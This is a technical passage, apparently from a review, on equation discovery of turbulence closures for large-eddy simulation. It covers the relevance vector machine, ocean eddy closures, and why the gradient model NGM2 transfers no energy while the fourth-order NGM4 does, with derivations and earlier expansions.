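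The number of snapshots can also overstate the amount of training data, because snapshots taken close together are almost identical. In *Learning physics-constrained subgrid-scale closures in the small-data regime*, Guan, Subel and colleagues (2022) found that, in forced turbulence, 2,000 closely spaced snapshots trained a network no better than 50 widely spaced ones from a simulation of the same length. Both sets did worse than 2,000 widely spaced snapshots, which required a simulation 40 times as long.

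The networks trained on little data struggled partly because they had not learned a basic symmetry, which is that rotating the flow must also rotate its subgrid term. The researchers tried adding rotated copies of the snapshots to the training data, building the symmetry into the network, and penalising errors in the total enstrophy transfer. Each method produced a stable and accurate LES from the small data set. A lack of data is therefore less of an obstacle than the 2021 results suggested, as long as the designers supply some of the physics.

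Extrapolating to higher Reynolds numbers was harder. In the 2021 study, a network trained at a Reynolds number of 8,000 was inaccurate at 32,000 and 64,000, with errors in the energy spectrum at the scale of the smallest resolved eddies. Retraining the last two layers corrected this and took 500 snapshots from the new flow, 1 per cent of the original number. With an extra layer to handle a finer grid, the method worked up to a Reynolds number of 128,000. But the 500 snapshots have to come from a DNS of the new flow, which nobody can run for the real atmosphere. *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models* (2025) continues work on the problem and presents a network as a closure for both simple test oceans and the global ocean.

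Nobody can read a physical law from the 927,041 numbers in the Guan network. Adam Subel and colleagues later analysed the network and found that it had learned a set of filters that each pick out a range of eddy sizes. This describes what the network does but does not give a formula that a physicist could derive or check. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026) similarly criticises many machine-learning closures as more accurate but lacking a transparent physical structure.

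### How the relevance vector machine finds a formula

Equation discovery produces a formula, so it avoids the problem of interpretation. The Chicago work uses the relevance vector machine, a form of regression that Michael Tipping introduced around 2000.

The user first draws up a library of candidate terms, such as (∂ū/∂x)² or (∂ū/∂x)(∂v̄/∂x), and computes each one at every grid point of every snapshot. On a grid of 128 by 128 points with 100 snapshots, each term gives a column of about 1.6 million numbers. The exact values of one stress component form another column, s. The method assumes that s is a weighted sum of the candidates,

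s = Φc

where Φ is the table of all the candidate columns and c is the list of weights. Jakhar and colleagues found it essential to rescale each column to a mean of zero and a variance of one, because high-order derivatives can be far larger than low-order ones.

An ordinary least-squares fit would give almost every candidate some weight, and the result would be hundreds of terms long. The relevance vector machine uses Bayesian regression instead, which gives each weight an uncertainty as well as a value. Before the fit, each weight has a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on zero, with its own variance vᵢ. If the errors of the fit have variance σ², the data change these distributions to new ones with mean c and covariance Σ:

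Σ = (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + V⁻¹)⁻¹

c = ΣΦᵀs/σ²

V is the diagonal matrix of the variances vᵢ, and the diagonal entries of Σ are the squared uncertainties of the weights. The algorithm also estimates each vᵢ from the data. If a term does not help the fit, its vᵢ shrinks towards zero, which forces its weight towards zero too. If two candidate terms have nearly the same pattern, their weights can remain uncertain because the data cannot determine how to divide the weight between them.

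The algorithm next removes every term whose weight has an uncertainty above a threshold, α, and refits the rest. It repeats this until no remaining weight exceeds the threshold for uncertainty. A larger α keeps more terms and gives a smaller error, while a small α may leave no terms.

To choose α, researchers plot the correlation between the formula and the exact stress against α. In the tests by Jakhar and colleagues, the correlation was zero at first, jumped above 0.8 or 0.9 once the formula had one or two terms, and then rose slowly towards 1 while the number of terms grew exponentially. Researchers pick the formula at the elbow of this curve, known as an L-curve, where extra terms begin to add little improvement.

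### A closure for ocean eddies

In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures*, Zanna and Bolton (2020) were the first to search for a subgrid closure in this way. They studied ocean eddies 10 to 100 km across, which hold most of the ocean's kinetic energy but are too small for typical climate models to resolve.

Their data came from MITgcm simulations of two simplified square oceans, in which a steady wind drives two large circulating currents and the jet between them sheds eddies. One ocean had a single layer and was 3,840 km wide, with a grid spacing of 3.75 km. The other had 15 levels and was 1,920 km wide, with a grid spacing of 7.5 km. They took 1,000 snapshots four days apart, smoothed them with a Gaussian filter 30 km wide, and put them on a 30 km grid. They used half the snapshots for the search and half to check the result.

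They searched for the subgrid force, −∇·τ, instead of the stress. Each candidate had to be the divergence of a flux, so that the closure could move momentum around but not create it. Limited computer memory restricted the library to second-order derivatives and products. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) describes a general trade-off in which a larger library can express more but makes the regression more complex and computationally demanding.

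Zanna and Bolton built the candidate terms from the vorticity ω, the shearing D = ∂u/∂y + ∂v/∂x and the stretching E = ∂u/∂x − ∂v/∂y of the filtered flow. For the single-layer ocean, a strict threshold left one term in each component of the force, which explained about 20 per cent of its variance. A looser threshold left three terms in each component, which explained 51 to 56 per cent. Six more functions would have raised this to as much as 80 per cent, but they preferred the shorter formula.

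For the 15-level ocean, a five-term version explained about 70 per cent. Written with the rows of each matrix in inner brackets, it is

force = κ∇·( [[−ωD, ωE], [ωE, ωD]] + ½(ω² + D² + E²)I )

where κ is a fitted constant and I is the identity matrix. This has exactly the form of NGM2. For a flow that does not converge or spread horizontally, substituting ω, D and E into NGM2 gives the same expression with κ = −Δ²/24. Zanna and Bolton pointed out the relation to the gradient model, and to a closure that James Anstey and Zanna had proposed on physical grounds in 2017. The match was not complete, however. The coefficient of NGM2 depends only on the filter, which was the same for both oceans, but the fitted κ was −4.9 × 10⁸ m² for the single-layer ocean and −8.7 × 10⁸ m² for the other.

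In offline tests, the single-layer formula reproduced the average and variability of the subgrid force well across most of the ocean. It also needed less data than a convolutional network trained for comparison, since halving the training data harmed only the network.

Online, the order reversed. Zanna and Bolton put both closures into a simpler, single-layer ocean model with a 30 km grid. At full strength, the formula made the simulation unstable, so they multiplied its output by 0.5 at every time step, a value they found by trial and error. The network needed a factor of 0.7, because at full strength it drove currents to speeds of about 10 metres per second. After this weakening, the formula raised the kinetic energy about halfway from the level of the coarse model to that of the 3.75 km model, while the network brought it within about 5 per cent of the finer model. (Zanna, in *Data-driven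 equation discovery ocean model*, reports that a later version of the formula reduced errors in a full ocean model.)

Genetic programming searches without a fixed library by combining simple quantities and operations into longer and longer expressions. In 2023, Ross and colleagues used it to find the structure of a closure, then tuned the coefficients with linear regression. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) describes a closure of this type for quasi-geostrophic turbulence that performed as well as neural networks on the training flow and generalised better. That closure contained higher-order derivatives, which Zanna and Bolton's library had left out.

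### The same formula in six flows

In a paper posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, Jakhar, Guan and their co-authors extended the search to more flows and a far larger library of candidates. If the ocean formula had come from too narrow a choice of candidates, the larger library should have contained a better one.

Three of their flows were forced two-dimensional turbulence. Two had a Reynolds number of 20,000, one forced at large scales and the other at small scales. The third was forced at large scales and had a Reynolds number of 100,000. The other three flows were Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the motion of a fluid between a warm lower plate and a cool upper one, simulated in a vertical slice. Their Rayleigh numbers, which measure how strongly the heating drives the flow, were 1 million or 40 million, and their Prandtl numbers, the ratio of viscosity to heat diffusion, were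 7 or 100.

Each candidate was a velocity derivative or a product of two, and each factor could be squared. The derivatives went up to eighth order, which gave 546 candidates for the stress. A similar library for the heat that small eddies carry included temperature and had 614 candidates. The researchers removed duplicates that follow from incompressibility, such as ∂v̄/∂y, which equals −∂ū/∂x. They used 100 snapshots for each search and 20 others for testing, but a single training snapshot gave practically the same formula. The convolutional network in the 2021 study had needed tens of thousands of snapshots, although for a different flow.

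They repeated the search for several filter widths and four filters: a Gaussian, a plain average, the two combined, and a sharp spectral cutoff. For the two-dimensional flows, every filter except the cutoff gave a formula with the same two terms in each stress component, and these were the terms of NGM2. The coefficients, averaged over components and filter widths, were also close to the theoretical ones. The table gives the number by which Jakhar and colleagues would have to divide Δ² to get each coefficient:

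| Filter | Re 20,000, large-scale forcing | Re 20,000, small-scale forcing | Re 100,000, large-scale forcing | NGM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 11.72 | 11.26 | 11.72 | 12 |
| Plain average | 11.38 | 10.95 | 11.37 | 12 |
| Gaussian, then plain average | 5.73 | 5.46 | 5.73 | 6 |

The fitted coefficients were 2 to 10 per cent larger than those of NGM2. The difference shrank as the filter became narrower, as one would expect if the missing higher-order terms caused it. The correlation with the exact stress was about 0.99.

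In convection, the search again produced the gradient model, with a single term in each component because the filter acted only in the horizontal direction. Filtering across the uneven vertical grid would have introduced errors. The fit was looser here, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 for the stress and 0.80 to 0.96 for the heat flux. With the sharp cutoff, for which the gradient model does not exist, the search failed, and correlations stayed below 0.4 even when the formula had many terms.

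Products of velocity gradients also appear in the errors of some numerical methods, so the algorithm might have picked up an artefact of the computation. The researchers ruled this out by calculating derivatives with spectral methods, which do not produce errors of that form, and by repeating the search on data filtered but kept on the fine DNS grid. They also tried libraries of only three to eight candidate terms, built from the strain and rotation of the flow. These included the strain term needed for an eddy viscosity, but the search still returned the gradient model, without its pressure-like part, and no eddy viscosity.

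The result occurs because the search scores formulas by mean squared error, which falls most when a formula includes the terms that make up most of the stress. The first term of the Taylor series makes up most of it. A correlation of 0.99 leaves only about 2 per cent of the variance (1 − 0.99²) for any further term to explain, so the L-curve bends at NGM2. Jakhar and colleagues expect the same outcome in any system where a filter acts on a product of two quantities, as long as the library contains the right terms.

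Every large-eddy simulation (LES) with the discovered closures failed, in all six flows and at every resolution tested. Ripples appeared near the grid scale and grew until the simulation blew up.

### Why the formula transfers no energy

In two-dimensional turbulence, the authors traced the problem to the energy transfer P, which NGM2 makes zero at every point. Let A be the matrix of resolved velocity gradients, Aᵢₖ = ∂ūᵢ/∂xₖ, and let Aᵀ be its transpose, with rows and columns exchanged. NGM2 is then τ = (Δ²/12)AAᵀ, the strain rate is S = ½(A + Aᵀ), and the transfer is

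P = −τᵢⱼSᵢⱼ = −(Δ²/12) tr(AAᵀS)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Putting in the expression for S gives

tr(AAᵀS) = ½tr(AAᵀA) + ½tr(AAᵀAᵀ)

A trace stays the same when one moves the last matrix of a product to the front, or transposes the whole product. The first operation turns AAᵀA into A²Aᵀ, and the second does the same to AAᵀAᵀ. Therefore

tr(AAᵀS) = tr(A²Aᵀ)

Because the flow is incompressible, ∂ū/∂x + ∂v̄/∂y = 0, so the trace of A is zero. A two-by-two matrix with zero trace has the form A = [[a, b], [c, −a]], and multiplying it by itself gives

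A² = (a² + bc)I

A² is (a² + bc) times the identity matrix, so tr(A²Aᵀ) = (a² + bc) tr(Aᵀ). The trace of Aᵀ is also zero, so P is zero for every two-dimensional incompressible flow.

For example, if A = [[1, 2], [3, −1]], then AAᵀ = [[5, 1], [1, 10]] and S = [[1, 2.5], [2.5, −1]]. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 5 + 2.5 + 2.5 − 10 = 0.

The example also shows that the transfer may depend on only a small part of the stress. In units of Δ²/12, the formula P = −(τ₁₁ − τ₂₂)S₁₁ − 2τ₁₂S₁₂ gives 5 − 5 = 0. If the true τ₁₂ were 0.9 instead of 1, the transfer would be 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. The real transfer comes entirely from the small part of the stress that NGM2 leaves out, and nothing directed the search toward that part.

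The directions in which the NGM2 stress is strongest and weakest always lie at 45 degrees to the directions in which the flow stretches and contracts. An eddy viscosity aligns the two sets of directions, which drains the most energy possible for a stress of that strength. In real turbulence the angle varies, and the sign of the energy transfer varies with it.

Jakhar and colleagues credit earlier researchers with this result. Shiyi Chen, Robert Ecke, Gregory Eyink and others found in 2003 and 2006 that NGM2 captures the transfer of enstrophy in two dimensions but not the transfer of energy, and B. T. Nadiga discussed this in 2008. Zanna and Bolton noted in 2020 that the Anstey–Zanna closure, which is NGM2 without its pressure-like part, conserves kinetic energy. The 2024 paper connected this known property to the failures of equation discovery.

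The proof that NGM2 transfers no energy is exact, but its link to the instability is inferred. A closure that transfers no energy cannot raise the total energy of the resolved flow, so the proof does not directly explain why a simulation blows up. NGM2 can still move energy from large eddies into ripples near the grid scale, and it cannot drain that energy from the resolved flow. NGM2 reproduced the stress spectrum and the enstrophy transfer well, with correlations above 0.95 for the latter. Zero energy transfer was the only major fault the authors found, and they call it the likely cause of the instability.

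### Convection, and the remedies proposed

The same explanation cannot hold for convection. When a filter acts in both directions, smoothing along x contributes −(Δ²/12)(a² + bc)∂ū/∂x to the transfer, and smoothing along y contributes the same expression with ∂v̄/∂y. The two cancel because the flow is incompressible. The convection simulations used only horizontal smoothing, so the first contribution remained. NGM2 transferred kinetic energy in both directions in these simulations, and its correlation with the true transfer was often above 0.95.

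In convection, Jakhar and colleagues found that NGM2 reproduced the overall transfer of potential energy, which warm fluid releases as it rises, fairly well but not its backscatter. In the flow with the lower Rayleigh number, the correlation for backscatter was 0.15 on the coarser grid and 0.46 on the finer one. Errors in backscatter had accompanied instability in the neural-network tests, so poor backscatter is a plausible cause of NGM2's failure in convection, but Jakhar and colleagues presented this explanation as less certain and called for more research.

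Their main proposal was to judge formulas by the energy transfer they predict as well as the stress. The relevance vector machine has a fixed error measure, but genetic programming and other kinds of symbolic regression let users add a penalty for getting the transfer wrong. The researchers also suggested examining which measures should decide where the elbow of the L-curve lies, because a plot of stress correlation cannot show that energy transfer is missing.

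They also considered whether the fault lay in something other than the mean squared error, since the convolutional network of 2021 had used essentially the same error and still gave stable simulations with accurate transfers. Unlike the relevance vector machine, the network made its own building blocks during training and was not limited to a handful of terms. The researchers therefore suggested larger libraries, libraries that evolve during the search, and candidate terms taken from trained networks. Another option was to add terms that depend on the flow's past, but this requires data that are detailed enough in time. *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures* attributes its failure to find such a term in ocean data to snapshots that were too far apart.

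Another problem was that the "true" stress changes with the filter. The paper cites methods that avoid using it by adjusting a closure until the coarse simulation follows the fine one, or until the two have the same long-term statistics. These methods directly target online performance, but errors that build up during the simulation can make the resulting formula harder to interpret.

Tapio Schneider, the journal editor who handled the paper, singled out the energy constraint in a short commentary. He wrote that it could force higher-order terms into the formula even though they have little effect on the mean squared error. The 2024 library already contained such terms, with derivatives up to eighth order, but the search had stopped before reaching them.

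## The equation found in 2025

The group's earlier search had stopped at NGM2 because its scoring did not reward formulas for getting the energy transfer right. For the new search, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh kept the relevance vector machine but changed the rule for the number of terms in the formula. Under the new rule, the search went one step further along the Taylor series, to a closure they named NGM4. The group had given a talk titled *Learning Stable and Generalizable Closed-form Equations for Geophysical Turbulence* at an American Physical Society meeting in March 2024, eighteen months before they posted the result.

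### Four flows and 930 candidate terms

The researchers simulated four two-dimensional flows to mimic the jets and vortices of the atmosphere and ocean. A steady force stirs each flow, and a drag proportional to the velocity slows it. The equations also include the Coriolis force, which deflects moving fluid on a rotating planet. This force varies with latitude at a rate written β, and the variation tends to organise eddies into east–west jets. The four flows differ in the size of their dominant eddies and in how energy and enstrophy cascade through them. In Cases 3 and 4, the stirring force acts at high wavenumbers, so it drives small eddies directly.

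The researchers used Gaussian-filtered DNS data on LES grids 4 to 64 times coarser than the DNS grid. Their main comparisons use LES grids with 128 points on a side for Cases 1 and 2, and 512 for Cases 3 and 4. They ran a separate search for each of the three stress components in each flow, and repeated the searches at several grid sizes. Each search used 100 snapshots for fitting and 20 from an independent set for testing.

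The library contained 930 candidate terms, compared with 546 for the stress in the group's previous study. Each candidate is a product of up to three factors:

[derivative of A]^p₁ × [derivative of B]^p₂ × [DC/Dt]^p₃

A and B each stand for a filtered velocity component, ū or v̄. The powers p₁, p₂ and p₃ can be 0, 1 or 2, and the derivatives can go up to eighth order in total. In the last factor, which is new, D/Dt is the rate of change that an observer drifting with the fluid would measure, and C is either the vorticity or a component of the strain rate. Terms of this kind let the stress depend on the recent past of the flow as well as its present state. The researchers included them because of the Mori–Zwanzig formalism, a result from statistical physics. It shows that eliminating some variables from a set of equations generally makes the equations for the remaining variables depend on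 those variables' history.

High-order derivatives are hard to compute accurately. Taking the eighth derivative of a wave multiplies its amplitude by the eighth power of its wavenumber. On a grid of 512 points, the largest wavenumber is 256, and its eighth power is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors could swamp the result. The researchers therefore calculated the derivatives with arbitrary-precision arithmetic, which keeps as many digits as the user specifies.

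The library also included single first derivatives of the velocity, so the search could have built a closure with a constant eddy viscosity. The search could not have built Smagorinsky's formula exactly, because |S| contains a square root and the library had only whole-number powers.

### Where the physics entered

As before, the regression minimised the squared error in one component of the stress, with no information about energy. It could hardly have included energy in this form, because the energy transfer P depends on all three components together and the algorithm fits them one at a time.

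The researchers used physics to choose the threshold α, which sets how many terms the formula keeps. Earlier studies had chosen α at the elbow of an L-curve based only on the stress correlation. Jakhar and the co-authors drew a second curve that also included three correlations for the energy transfer: one for the total transfer P, one for the forward transfer (P > 0) and one for the backscatter (P < 0). A formula now had to reproduce the stress and both directions of energy transfer to reach the elbow. The main text of the preprint does not specify the weight of each correlation.

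With the old measure, the elbow again fell at NGM2. NGM2 transfers no energy, so it cannot reproduce any pattern of transfer, and with the new measure the elbow moved to a higher threshold, where the formula was NGM2 plus one more group of terms. This formula's stress correlation was above 0.99, barely different from NGM2's, but it did transfer energy.

The same curves appeared for all four flows and every grid size. At a still higher threshold, the search returned a longer formula, NGM6, but the gain in correlation was negligible. Memory terms never appeared, and none of the three formulas contains an eddy-viscosity term.

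The energy criterion therefore determined only where to stop in the sequence of formulas that the regression produced as α increased. The sequence itself depended on the stress error alone. If the fourth-order terms had not improved the fit to the stress at all, the energy criterion could not have led to their inclusion. In 2023, the group had instead proposed adding a penalty for errors in the energy transfer to the quantity that the algorithm minimises.

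### The formulas

NGM4 is

τᵢⱼ = (Δ²/12)(∂ūᵢ/∂xₖ)(∂ūⱼ/∂xₖ) + (Δ⁴/288)(∂²ūᵢ/∂xₖ∂xₗ)(∂²ūⱼ/∂xₖ∂xₗ)

and NGM6 adds

(Δ⁶/10,368)(∂³ūᵢ/∂xₖ∂xₗ∂xₘ)(∂³ūⱼ/∂xₖ∂xₗ∂xₘ)

Here τᵢⱼ is the subgrid stress, ūᵢ is the filtered velocity in direction i, Δ is the filter width, and the indices k, l and m are each summed over the directions x and y. The numbers 12, 288 and 10,368 equal n! × 12ⁿ for n = 1, 2 and 3.

Written out for the component τ₁₂, with subscripts for derivatives, NGM4 is

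τ₁₂ = (Δ²/12)(ūₓv̄ₓ + ū_y v̄_y) + (Δ⁴/288)(ūₓₓv̄ₓₓ + 2ūₓ_y v̄ₓ_y + ū_yy v̄_yy)

The factor of 2 appears because the sum counts the mixed derivative twice, once in each order. Each stress component has two products at second order, three at fourth order and four at sixth order. An LES with NGM4 needs second derivatives of the velocity to calculate the stress, and one more derivative to turn the stress into a force. Smagorinsky's eddy viscosity and the usual closures based on the local strain and rotation contain only first derivatives. That is why the small libraries that Jakhar and colleagues built from strain and rotation in their earlier study could not have produced the fourth-order term.

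The formula has no adjustable constant, but it does require the correct value of Δ. The preprint describes Δ as the LES grid spacing, but the study follows the procedure of the group's earlier paper, in which the filter is twice as wide as that spacing. The coefficients above match a Gaussian filter of variance Δ²/12 only if Δ is the filter width. Using the grid spacing instead would make the second-order term a quarter of its correct size and the fourth-order term a sixteenth. envfluids' *Py2D*, the group's open-source flow solver, includes all three closures under the names GM2, GM4 and GM6.

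### Deriving the series by hand

The fourth-order term comes from continuing the Taylor expansion that gives NGM2. As before, take a velocity u that varies in one direction, and write q for the variance of the filter, Δ²/12. For a Gaussian filter the average of r² is q, the average of r⁴ is 3q², and odd powers of r average to zero. The filtered velocity is then

ū = u + (q/2)uₓₓ + (q²/8)uₓₓₓₓ + …

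The filter acts on u² in the same way:

filtered(u²) = u² + (q/2)(u²)ₓₓ + (q²/8)(u²)ₓₓₓₓ + …

Expanding the derivatives of u² and subtracting ū² leaves

τ = q uₓ² + q²(uₓuₓₓₓ + ½uₓₓ²) + …

This still contains the unfiltered velocity. At second order one could simply replace uₓ by ūₓ, but now the difference between them matters. Since uₓ = ūₓ − (q/2)ūₓₓₓ + …, the first term becomes

q uₓ² = qūₓ² − q²ūₓūₓₓₓ + …

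The product ūₓūₓₓₓ cancels, and what remains is NGM4 in one dimension:

τ = qūₓ² + ½q²ūₓₓ² + …

The cancellation depends on the filter. For a plain average over the length Δ, the average of r⁴ is 1.8q² instead of 3q², and the same calculation gives

τ = qūₓ² − 0.4q²ūₓūₓₓₓ + 0.2q²ūₓₓ² + …

The second-order term is the same for both filters, and NGM2 works for any filter with the right variance. The fourth-order part differs between the two, and NGM4 is correct only for a Gaussian filter.

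A second derivation gives all the terms at once. A Gaussian filter multiplies a wave of wavenumber k by exp(−qk²/2). Take one wave in u with wavenumber k₁ and one in v with wavenumber k₂. Their product is a wave with wavenumber k₁ + k₂. (Negative wavenumbers cover the difference of the two.) Filtering the product multiplies it by exp(−q(k₁ + k₂)²/2), while filtering the waves before multiplying them gives exp(−q(k₁² + k₂²)/2). The ratio of the two factors is

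exp(−qk₁k₂)

In complex notation, differentiating a wave multiplies it by ik, so differentiating both waves once multiplies their product by (ik₁)(ik₂) = −k₁k₂. Each power of −k₁k₂ therefore stands for one more derivative of both factors. Expanding the exponential as 1 + z + z²/2! + z³/3! + … gives

filtered(uv) = ūv̄ + qūₓv̄ₓ + (q²/2!)ūₓₓv̄ₓₓ + (q³/3!)ūₓₓₓv̄ₓₓₓ + …

Every flow is a sum of waves, so the formula applies to each pair of waves in it. In two dimensions, k₁k₂ becomes a sum over the x and y directions, which produces the sums over k, l and m in the full closures. The factorials in NGM4 and NGM6 come from the exponential's power series.

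Hausmann and van Wachem (2026), in *Consistent closure modeling in large eddy simulations by direct approximation*, use a property of the Gaussian filter that makes the gradient terms easier to picture. Widening the filter smooths a field in the same way that heat spreads through a solid:

∂ū/∂q = ½∇²ū

The filtered product of u and v spreads in this way too. The product of the filtered fields, ūv̄, does not. It obeys

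∂(ūv̄)/∂q = ½∇²(ūv̄) − ∇ū·∇v̄

Subtracting one from the other shows that the stress also spreads as the filter widens, but with a source term, ∇ū·∇v̄. The stress is zero with no filter, and the product of the resolved gradients continually adds to it as the filter widens. NGM2 estimates the stress by multiplying the present rate by q. This estimate tends to be too low because the gradients were steeper when the filter was narrower. The higher-order terms correct for this.

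The expansion also connects NGM4 to the Leonard, cross and Reynolds stresses. In one dimension, up to order q², the first two are

L = qūₓ² + q²(ūₓūₓₓₓ + ½ūₓₓ²)

C = −q²ūₓūₓₓₓ

and their sum is NGM4. The closure therefore includes the leading part of the cross stress, which NGM2 omits. The Reynolds stress starts with ¼q³ūₓₓₓ². NGM6 is the first closure in the series to include it. The sixth-order term of NGM6 has the coefficient 1/6 instead of 1/4, because the Leonard and cross stresses also contribute at that order.

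### A sine wave

For a single wave one can compare the closures with the exact answer. Let u = sin(kx), and choose the filter so that k²Δ²/12 = 0.5, which makes the wave about 2.6 filter widths long. The filter reduces the wave's amplitude to exp(−0.25), or 78 per cent. Before filtering, the average of u² over a wavelength is ½, and filtering does not change the average. The average of ū² is ½exp(−0.5) = 0.3033. The exact mean stress is the difference between the two:

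0.5 − 0.3033 = 0.1967

Each derivative multiplies the wave's amplitude by k, so the nth term of the series is the previous one multiplied by k²Δ²/12 and divided by n. The second-order term averages 0.5 × 0.3033 = 0.1516, the fourth-order term adds (0.5²/2) × 0.3033 = 0.0379, and the sixth-order term adds (0.5³/6) × 0.3033 = 0.0063. With these terms added in turn, NGM2 gives 0.1516, or 77 per cent of the exact stress, NGM4 gives 0.1895, or 96 per cent, and NGM6 gives 0.1959, or 99.6 per cent.

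The series is less accurate for shorter waves. The shortest wave the LES grid can hold is two grid spacings long, which is one filter width. For this wave, k²Δ²/12 is 3.29, and NGM2, NGM4 and NGM6 give 13, 34 and 57 per cent of the mean stress. The series still converges to the right answer, but it needs many more terms. A two-term closure therefore works well only if most of the stress comes from eddies a few filter widths across.

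These figures test the stress, not the energy transfer. A single sine wave in an incompressible flow must be a shear, with the fluid moving at right angles to the direction in which its speed varies. The mean stress exchanges no energy with such a flow, so a closure could reproduce the stress perfectly without giving any information about P.

### Why the fourth-order term transfers energy

The proof that NGM2 transfers no energy depends on a match between the stress and the strain. Both come from the same matrix A of velocity gradients, and for a two-by-two matrix with zero trace the products in P cancel. The fourth-order stress comes from different matrices, B₁ = ∂A/∂x and B₂ = ∂A/∂y, and equals

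(Δ⁴/288)(B₁B₁ᵀ + B₂B₂ᵀ)

B₁ and B₂ also have zero trace, so the cancellation would occur if the formula for P combined each one with its own strain. But P combines them with the strain S of the original matrix A:

P = −(Δ⁴/288)[tr(B₁B₁ᵀS) + tr(B₂B₂ᵀS)]

The velocity gradients at a point do not determine how those gradients change nearby, so nothing forces this sum to be zero.

One can see the transfer by placing the sine wave in a larger flow that stretches it. Let

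u = ax, v = −ay + sin(kx)

where a is a constant rate of stretching. If a is positive, the large flow stretches the fluid along x and squeezes it along y. It lengthens the ripple in v. Without viscosity or forcing each parcel of fluid keeps its vorticity, and a longer ripple with the same vorticity moves faster, so the ripple gains energy from the large flow. If a is negative, the large flow compresses the ripple, which loses energy to it.

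For a Gaussian filter the exact energy transfer in this flow is

P = a(τ_ripple − (Δ²/12)(∂v̄_ripple/∂x)²)

where τ_ripple is the stress of the sine wave alone. The subtracted term is the NGM2 stress of the same wave. The transfer thus equals the stretching rate times exactly the part of the stress that NGM2 leaves out. With k²Δ²/12 = 0.5 as before, the averages over a wavelength are:

| | Mean stress of the wave | Mean energy transfer |
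|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.1967 | 0.0451a |
| NGM2 | 0.1516 (77%) | 0 |
| NGM4 | 0.1895 (96%) | 0.0379a (84%) |
| NGM6 | 0.1959 (99.6%) | 0.0442a (98%) |

NGM4 is less accurate for the energy transfer than for the stress, because the largest term of the stress contributes nothing to the transfer. For a wave one filter width long, NGM4 gives 24 per cent of the transfer and NGM6 gives 50 per cent. Real turbulence contains waves of many lengths and directions, so these percentages do not predict how well the closures perform in a simulation.

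The sign of the transfer follows the sign of a, so the same formula gives forward transfer where the flow lengthens the ripple and backscatter where the flow compresses it. An eddy viscosity drains energy from the large flow in both cases. The transfer can change sign because every term in the series multiplies two velocity derivatives. Reversing the whole flow therefore leaves the stress unchanged but reverses the signs of the strain and P. Carati, Winckelmans and Jeanmart (2001), in *On the modelling of the subgrid-scale and filtered-scale stress tensors*, pointed out that, without viscosity and ignoring the effects of the grid, a stress of this kind therefore gives dynamics that can run backwards in time as well as forwards. NGM4 is not guaranteed to remove energy, and whether it does so on balance depends on how the small resolved eddies line up with the large ones.

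### Earlier expansions

Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh wrote in the abstract of the 2025 preprint that earlier analytical work had found only the second-order expansion. In the conclusion, they called the new closure analytically derivable "yet previously ignored". This is wrong about the mathematics, because other researchers had published the whole series decades before.

In *Multi-Scale Gradient Expansion of the Turbulent Stress Tensor* (2006), Eyink credits Yeo and Bedford (1988), Leonard (1997) and Carati and co-authors (2001) with a closed formula for the stress in terms of the filtered velocity and its gradients. They obtained it by undoing the filter to recover the original velocity, calculating the stress from that, and expanding the result. In *Exact expansions for filtered-scales modelling with a wide class of LES filters* (1999), Carati, Winckelmans and Jeanmart state that Yeo and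 Leonard had each proposed the exact expansion for the Gaussian filter, and they generalise it to other filters. Hausmann and van Wachem credit Vreman and co-authors (1996) with an exact infinite series for common filters. *Large Eddy Simulation, Turbulent Transport and the Renormalization Group* (2013) gives a related expansion explicitly to all orders.

Eyink also wrote out the fourth-order term, for any filter that treats all directions alike:

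τᵢⱼ = (C₂ℓ²/d)(∂uᵢ/∂xₖ)(∂uⱼ/∂xₖ) + [C₄ℓ⁴/2d(d + 2)](∂²uᵢ/∂xₖ∂xₗ)(∂²uⱼ/∂xₖ∂xₗ) + [(dC₄ − (d + 2)C₂²)ℓ⁴/4d²(d + 2)]∇²uᵢ∇²uⱼ

Here d is the number of dimensions, ℓ is the length scale of the filter, and C₂ℓ² and C₄ℓ⁴ are the averages of |r|² and |r|⁴. For a Gaussian with variance q in each direction, these averages are dq and d(d + 2)q². The last coefficient is then zero, and the other two are q and q²/2. The velocity u in the formula has been smoothed by a filter of adjustable width. If this is the same Gaussian filter used for the stress, u is ū and the formula is NGM4.

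Eyink did not propose using it that way. His 2006 paper focuses more on the physics of energy transfer than on closures, and it applies the expansion to three-dimensional flows using only first derivatives. He also argues there that the closed series only appears to solve the closure problem. Some filters have no inverse, and inverting those that do amplifies the smallest eddies without limit. The series therefore fails to converge for many velocity fields, including some smooth ones with finite energy. Eyink's own expansion does converge, but it needs the velocities of both the resolved and unresolved eddies, so an LES cannot use it without a way to estimate the unresolved velocities.

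On a computer grid, the series does converge, because the grid holds a finite number of waves and the series converges for each pair of them. But it converges to the stress of a flow that contains only the waves the LES grid can hold, so adding terms cannot restore the effect of eddies that coarse-graining has removed. *On the modelling of the subgrid-scale and filtered-scale stress tensors* applies the exact expansion to the stress that comes mainly from the smooth filter. It argues for using an eddy viscosity to represent the stress that comes mainly from the grid, for which no exact result exists.

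Modellers also had practical reasons to stop early. Leonard and Winckelmans (1999), in *A tensor-diffusivity subgrid model for large eddy simulation*, started from the exact series and kept two terms, the product of the filtered velocities and the gradient term, which together amount to NGM2. They noted that this gives negative diffusion in the directions in which the flow stretches. Hausmann and van Wachem object to using any of the higher terms on a coarse grid, because multiplying two fields that contain wavenumbers up to some limit produces wavenumbers up to twice that limit, which the grid cannot represent. Their own expansion filters every product again to remove these wavenumbers. A modeller who had seen NGM2 blow up had little reason to expect that a term with more derivatives would stabilize the simulation.

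The preprint's reference list includes Leonard's 1997 paper and the 2001 paper by Carati and co-authors, but the text cites them only for the high correlation of NGM2 and the low correlation of eddy-viscosity closures. The claim to novelty is stronger if narrowed. None of these precedents identifies the fourth-order truncation as the point where a closure for two-dimensional turbulence starts to transfer energy, and the Chicago group then ran simulations to test whether that was enough to keep an LES stable.

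## How the equation performed in the Chicago tests

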